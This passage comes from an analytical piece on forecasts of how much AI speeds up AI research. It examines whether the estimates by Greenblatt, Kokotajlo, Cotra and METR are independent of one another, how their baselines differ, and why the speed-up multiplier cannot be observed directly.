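The agreement among some of these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Greenblatt describes the formula for converting labour into progress as a simplified version of the AI Futures model, and a METR researcher's model of when AI will automate research is another. Kokotajlo used Greenblatt's private estimate in August, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. If the estimates share a mistaken assumption about how labour and compute combine, they could agree and all be wrong.

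Their baselines also differ. The 2024 survey compared progress with a world without AI systems from after 2022. Greenblatt's baseline for labour uplift is no AI assistance, or only systems from 2020. METR's twofold figure is relative to Anthropic's own earlier pace.

Forecasters can wait to see who was right about a benchmark score or a company's revenue, but not about the multiplier. The multiplier compares the pace of research with AI to the pace without it, which nobody observes because no leading company runs a second laboratory with the same staff and chips but no AI. Narayanan adds that even true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

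Greenblatt proposes surveying company employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and have thought about them in detail, even if they are not a representative sample. This should reduce the confusion that affected the 2024 survey. But employees interested in AI forecasting are also the most likely to have read these models, so their answers might add less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of respondents.
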